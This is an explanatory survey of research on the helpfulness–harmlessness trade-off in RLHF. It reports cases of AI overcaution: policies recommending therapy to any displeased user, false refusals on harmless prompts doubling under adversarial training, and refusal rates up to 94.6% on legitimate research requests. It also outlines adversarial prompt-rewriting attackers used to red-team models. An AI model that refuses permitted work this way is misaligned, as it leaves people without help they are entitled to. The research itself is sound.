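Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They scored a 52-billion-parameter policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Its harmlessness scores lay in the upper tail of the labelled data, where there were few comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the labelled range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

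"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to the instructions given to workers. Workers in the red-teaming task chose the more harmful response, so conversations got worse as they went on, and the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a good reply to a hostile user looks like. The missing skill, which the paper calls "hostage negotiation", is explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final training step partly solved the problem.

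They also trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-teaming. Reward models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. On a red-teaming prompt, the response that does more of what the user asked is usually the worse one, but a reward model trained only on helpfulness scores it higher. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both preferences, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Adding comparisons of summaries did not reduce accuracy on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

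In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the same data to train 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both. The harmlessness-only models picked the right response in 16% of a set of hard chat comparisons, against 96% for the helpfulness-only models and 94% for the mixed ones. On one test whose worse responses look good on the surface, the harmlessness-only models did best, with 74%, against 23% for helpfulness-only and 21% for mixed. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. A simpler explanation is that it trains the model to give lower scores to whatever looks helpful, which is the right rule on that test.

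Nearly half of the neurons linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model pushed the mixed model's judgments in opposite directions. This is good evidence of interference in small reward models, though the 2022 results suggest that the interference weakens as models get larger.

### What a combined score can hide

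The experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used HH data with both kinds of prompt, but they report one score for the two together. With DPO on Alpaca2, the gain in that score was 0.17. Suppose a quarter of the test prompts are red-teaming attempts. An equal gain of 0.17 on both kinds would produce this result, and so would a gain of 0.98 on red-teaming prompts with a *loss* of 0.10 on all the others:

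$$0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.75 \times (-0.10) = 0.17$$

The policies may have started refusing ordinary questions, because about a quarter of the exemplars were prewritten refusals, which always counted as better than the policy's own response. The policies improved on the mixture of prompts, as judged by a reward model for that mixture, but this doesn't show that both helpfulness and harmlessness improved, or rule out unnecessary refusals. Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately and adding harmless questions that sound dangerous would check both without any new training.

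### Separate models for reward and cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, starting at the labelling stage. Annotators at a data company marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, but only 62% when asked for a single overall preference. Some of the noise in ordinary labels therefore seems to come from people weighing the two aims differently.

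The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_+)-C(y_-))\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_+\,C(y_+))+\log\sigma(s_-\,C(y_-))\big]$$

where $y_+$ is the more harmful response of a pair, $y_-$ is the other, and each $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked unsafe and $-1$ for a safe one. The first part is the usual ranking loss. The second makes costs positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones, so zero becomes a meaningful boundary, which it is not in an ordinary reward model.

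Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $b$. As in pessimistic training, a multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\geq 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - b\big)\Big]$$

The policy in effect maximises $R - \lambda C$, and after each policy update the multiplier changes by the rule

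$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-b)\big)$$

with step size $\alpha$. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it.

Suppose the policy can answer a dangerous request in three ways:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 3 | $\lambda$ is below 0.375 |
| Explanation with a safe alternative | 2.5 | −1 | $\lambda$ is between 0.375 and 1.25 |
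| Flat refusal | 0 | −3 | $\lambda$ is above 1.25 |

Let the limit be 0, the multiplier start at 0.30, and $\alpha$ be 0.5. Dai and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.04, which require many more updates. Full answers score best at first, so the policy shifts towards them, and the rest of its outputs are explanations.

| Update | Share of full answers | Average cost | Multiplier afterwards |
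|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 10% | −0.6 | 0.42 |

The multiplier grows faster the further the average cost is above the limit. After the third update it has passed 0.375, so explanations score higher than full answers and the policy shifts back toward explanations. Once the average cost is below the limit, the penalty starts to fall, before it has reached the level at which flat refusals would score highest.

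A weakness of the constraint is that it limits only the average cost. In the example, a policy that gives the full answer 25% of the time and the explanation 75% of the time satisfies it, with an average cost of exactly 0. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every response, but found that impractical with reinforcement learning. A stricter limit helps, since with $b = -1$ always giving the explanation becomes the best policy in the example. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two.

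### Results, and the strongest successors

After three rounds, human judges rated the trained 7-billion-parameter model 364 Elo points above the original Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness. These leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also included new labels on the latest model's responses, and the later rounds added new red-teaming prompts.

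A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of adapting the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R - \nu C$, where $R$ scores helpfulness and $C$ scores harmfulness, with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Low values sacrificed harmlessness, high values sacrificed helpfulness, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In principle, a well-chosen fixed weight can come close to the same optimum, and seven widely spaced values may have missed it. In practice, the adaptive multiplier lets a developer choose an acceptable level of harmfulness instead of searching for a weight.

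The cost model is also learned, and distribution shift affects it too. It classified 96% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the later two. The test data changed between rounds, but one would expect a drop like this as obvious violations disappear.

Later methods mostly change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its limit with high probability. The limit is still on the learned cost, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

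*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives the clearest figures on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method, PbCRL, uses a cost model designed to capture rare responses with very high costs. Win rates are measured against the SFT model.

| Method | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward alone | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
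| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PbCRL improves on Safe RLHF by 5.6 points for harmlessness without losing helpfulness. A policy that maximises only reward should earn at least as much of it as one that must also satisfy a constraint, yet PPO's reward, in the first row, is much lower. The PPO run probably stopped before reaching its optimum, so the table isn't evidence that a constraint makes a model more helpful.

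*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a method that trains directly on preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, without a reward model. Across five weightings of the two objectives, the paper reports a better trade-off than competing methods on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

### When the prompts shift

All these methods take the prompts as given, but a deployed model also receives requests unlike those in its training data. Several groups therefore train a second model to write difficult prompts.

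Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, set up the game

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The prompt writer $\mu$ learns to produce prompts on which the policy $\pi$ earns a low reward, and the policy learns to answer them well. In the experiments, the reward was the probability that a safety classifier assigned to the response being safe. The two models train in turns, 200 steps for the policy and then 400 for the prompt writer.

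The diversity term $R_{\text{div}}$ is higher for prompts unlike earlier ones. It averages two measures, one based on shared word sequences and one on similarity of meaning. Without such a term, the prompt writer's theoretical solution is to produce the single worst prompt every time. The trained model came close to this, turning quite different starting prompts into almost the same question.

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave an unsafe response to three sets of harmful prompts.

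| Training | Anthropic red-teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Game without diversity term | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Game with diversity term | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary RLHF comes from the diversity term, so covering many kinds of prompt seems to matter more than finding the hardest kind. But the experiment doesn't measure helpfulness, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work, so a policy that refused everything would score close to 0% in all three columns.

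Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) provides the missing figures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, started from the harmlessness half of the HH data. An attacker model rewrites each prompt $x$ in eight ways, and every version $x'$ gets the score

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')} \;-\; 0.2\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}$$

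A rewording of the prompt scores high if it makes the policy favour the rejected response, with a discount if it does the same to the reference model. The attacker trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring rewording to its lowest-scoring one. The policy trains with DPO on the original pair of responses, with the highest-scoring rewording as the prompt. The method needs no judge or new labels, and it has no explicit diversity term.

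| Mistral 7B | Unsafe responses | Success of plain harmful requests | General quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Refusals of harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% | 56.3% | 6.78 | 20.0% |
| DPO | 2.1% | 32.5% | 6.85 | 29.3% |
| APL with a fixed attacker | 1.3% | 31.3% | 6.53 | 31.6% |
| APL | 0.4% | 11.3% | 6.59 | 40.9% |

False refusals rose with each improvement in safety and doubled overall. MT-Bench scores hardly changed because the benchmark contains ordinary questions, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the increase in refusals. The paper's abstract describes utility as competitive and doesn't mention the refusals, though its limitations section does. With Llama 3 8B, which already refused 44% of the harmless prompts, APL changed both safety and refusals only slightly.

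Keeping the old labels may contribute to the problem, because people judged the two responses as answers to the original prompt. If a rewrite makes the request harmless, a refusal they preferred is no longer the better response, but APL still trains the policy to give it. Training only on harmlessness pairs is probably the larger cause, since nothing in the data rewards answering.

Two related methods are designed to protect usefulness. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) adds a loss that keeps the policy close to its own earlier answers, and reports greater safety on 14 benchmarks while preserving general ability. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender goals that are not exact opposites, and keeps or improves the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B.

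### Measuring over-refusal

Refusal rates vary enormously between commercial models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein-design research in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The requests came in groups of three that differed only in whether the target protein was benign, borderline or potentially dangerous. This allows a better measure than the overall rate:

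$$J = \text{refusal rate on dangerous targets} - \text{refusal rate on benign targets}$$

A model that refuses 95% of both dangerous and harmless targets has a $J$ of 0, while one that refuses 90% of the dangerous targets and 10% of the harmless ones has a $J$ of 0.8. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it didn't refuse more of the dangerous targets.

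A high $J$ isn't always desirable, because even the requests about dangerous targets had a legitimate research purpose. The refusals also can't all be attributed to preference training, because on a separate set of plainly harmful requests, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the differences as properties of the service, not of the model's weights.

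### Lost capability

Safety training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. *Safety Tax* (2025) found this loss in models trained to reason at length before answering, and named it the "safety tax". Training on short, direct refusals made these models safer than training on longer safety reasoning did, but it also reduced their accuracy more.

Distribution shift may also cause much of the loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples harm a model because other models wrote them. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rephrase three safety datasets in its own words, then fine-tuned it separately on the original and rephrased versions. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

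| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rephrased | Safety, original text | Safety, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rephrasing recovered 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and only 20% with STAR-1. The similarity of the rephrased data to the model's own outputs may not explain all of the recovery. DirectRefusal contains very short, fixed reasoning, and a rewrite in the model's own style may simply restore its usual reasoning before answering. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the figures may not apply to preference training.

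Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the update instead of the data. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If they point in conflicting directions, meaning $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the safety gradient is $g_s = (1,-1)$ and the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (0,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(1,0)$, which improves safety without harming reasoning. For models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the team reports better safety, fewer false refusals and no loss of reasoning ability. The correction fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small, and only on the kinds of reasoning task in the training data.

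### A fact about the aims or about the data?

Part of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the aims themselves. When the most useful answer to a request is also dangerous, no labelling scheme can make one response best on both counts. The aims also conflict when a request has both innocent and harmful uses, because the model can't distinguish users with innocent purposes from those with harmful ones.

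How much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends on the prompts. Red-teaming prompts are an extreme sample, since workers wrote them so that helping would be harmful, and they are the main reason one aim predicts the other so badly in HH data. On many other requests, a more careful and accurate answer is both more helpful and less harmful. In the PbCRL comparison, a model trained on helpfulness alone still won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons against the SFT model.

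The rest seems to come from data and training. Refusing a harmless question makes a model neither more helpful nor safer, so the doubling of false refusals under APL is an error rather than a requirement of safety. In RefusalBench, seven models refused every plainly harmful request but differed widely in how often they refused the research questions. At least some could therefore become more helpful without becoming less safe, although filters may account for part of the difference.

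A developer could use the kind of data Dai and colleagues collected to test how much of the trade-off is avoidable. People would rate the current policy's responses to borderline prompts for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including some pairs of two refusals and some pairs of two answers. The developer would then retrain the model and measure harmful responses and false refusals separately. If false refusals fell while harmful responses stayed level, the old data had been causing the extra refusals.
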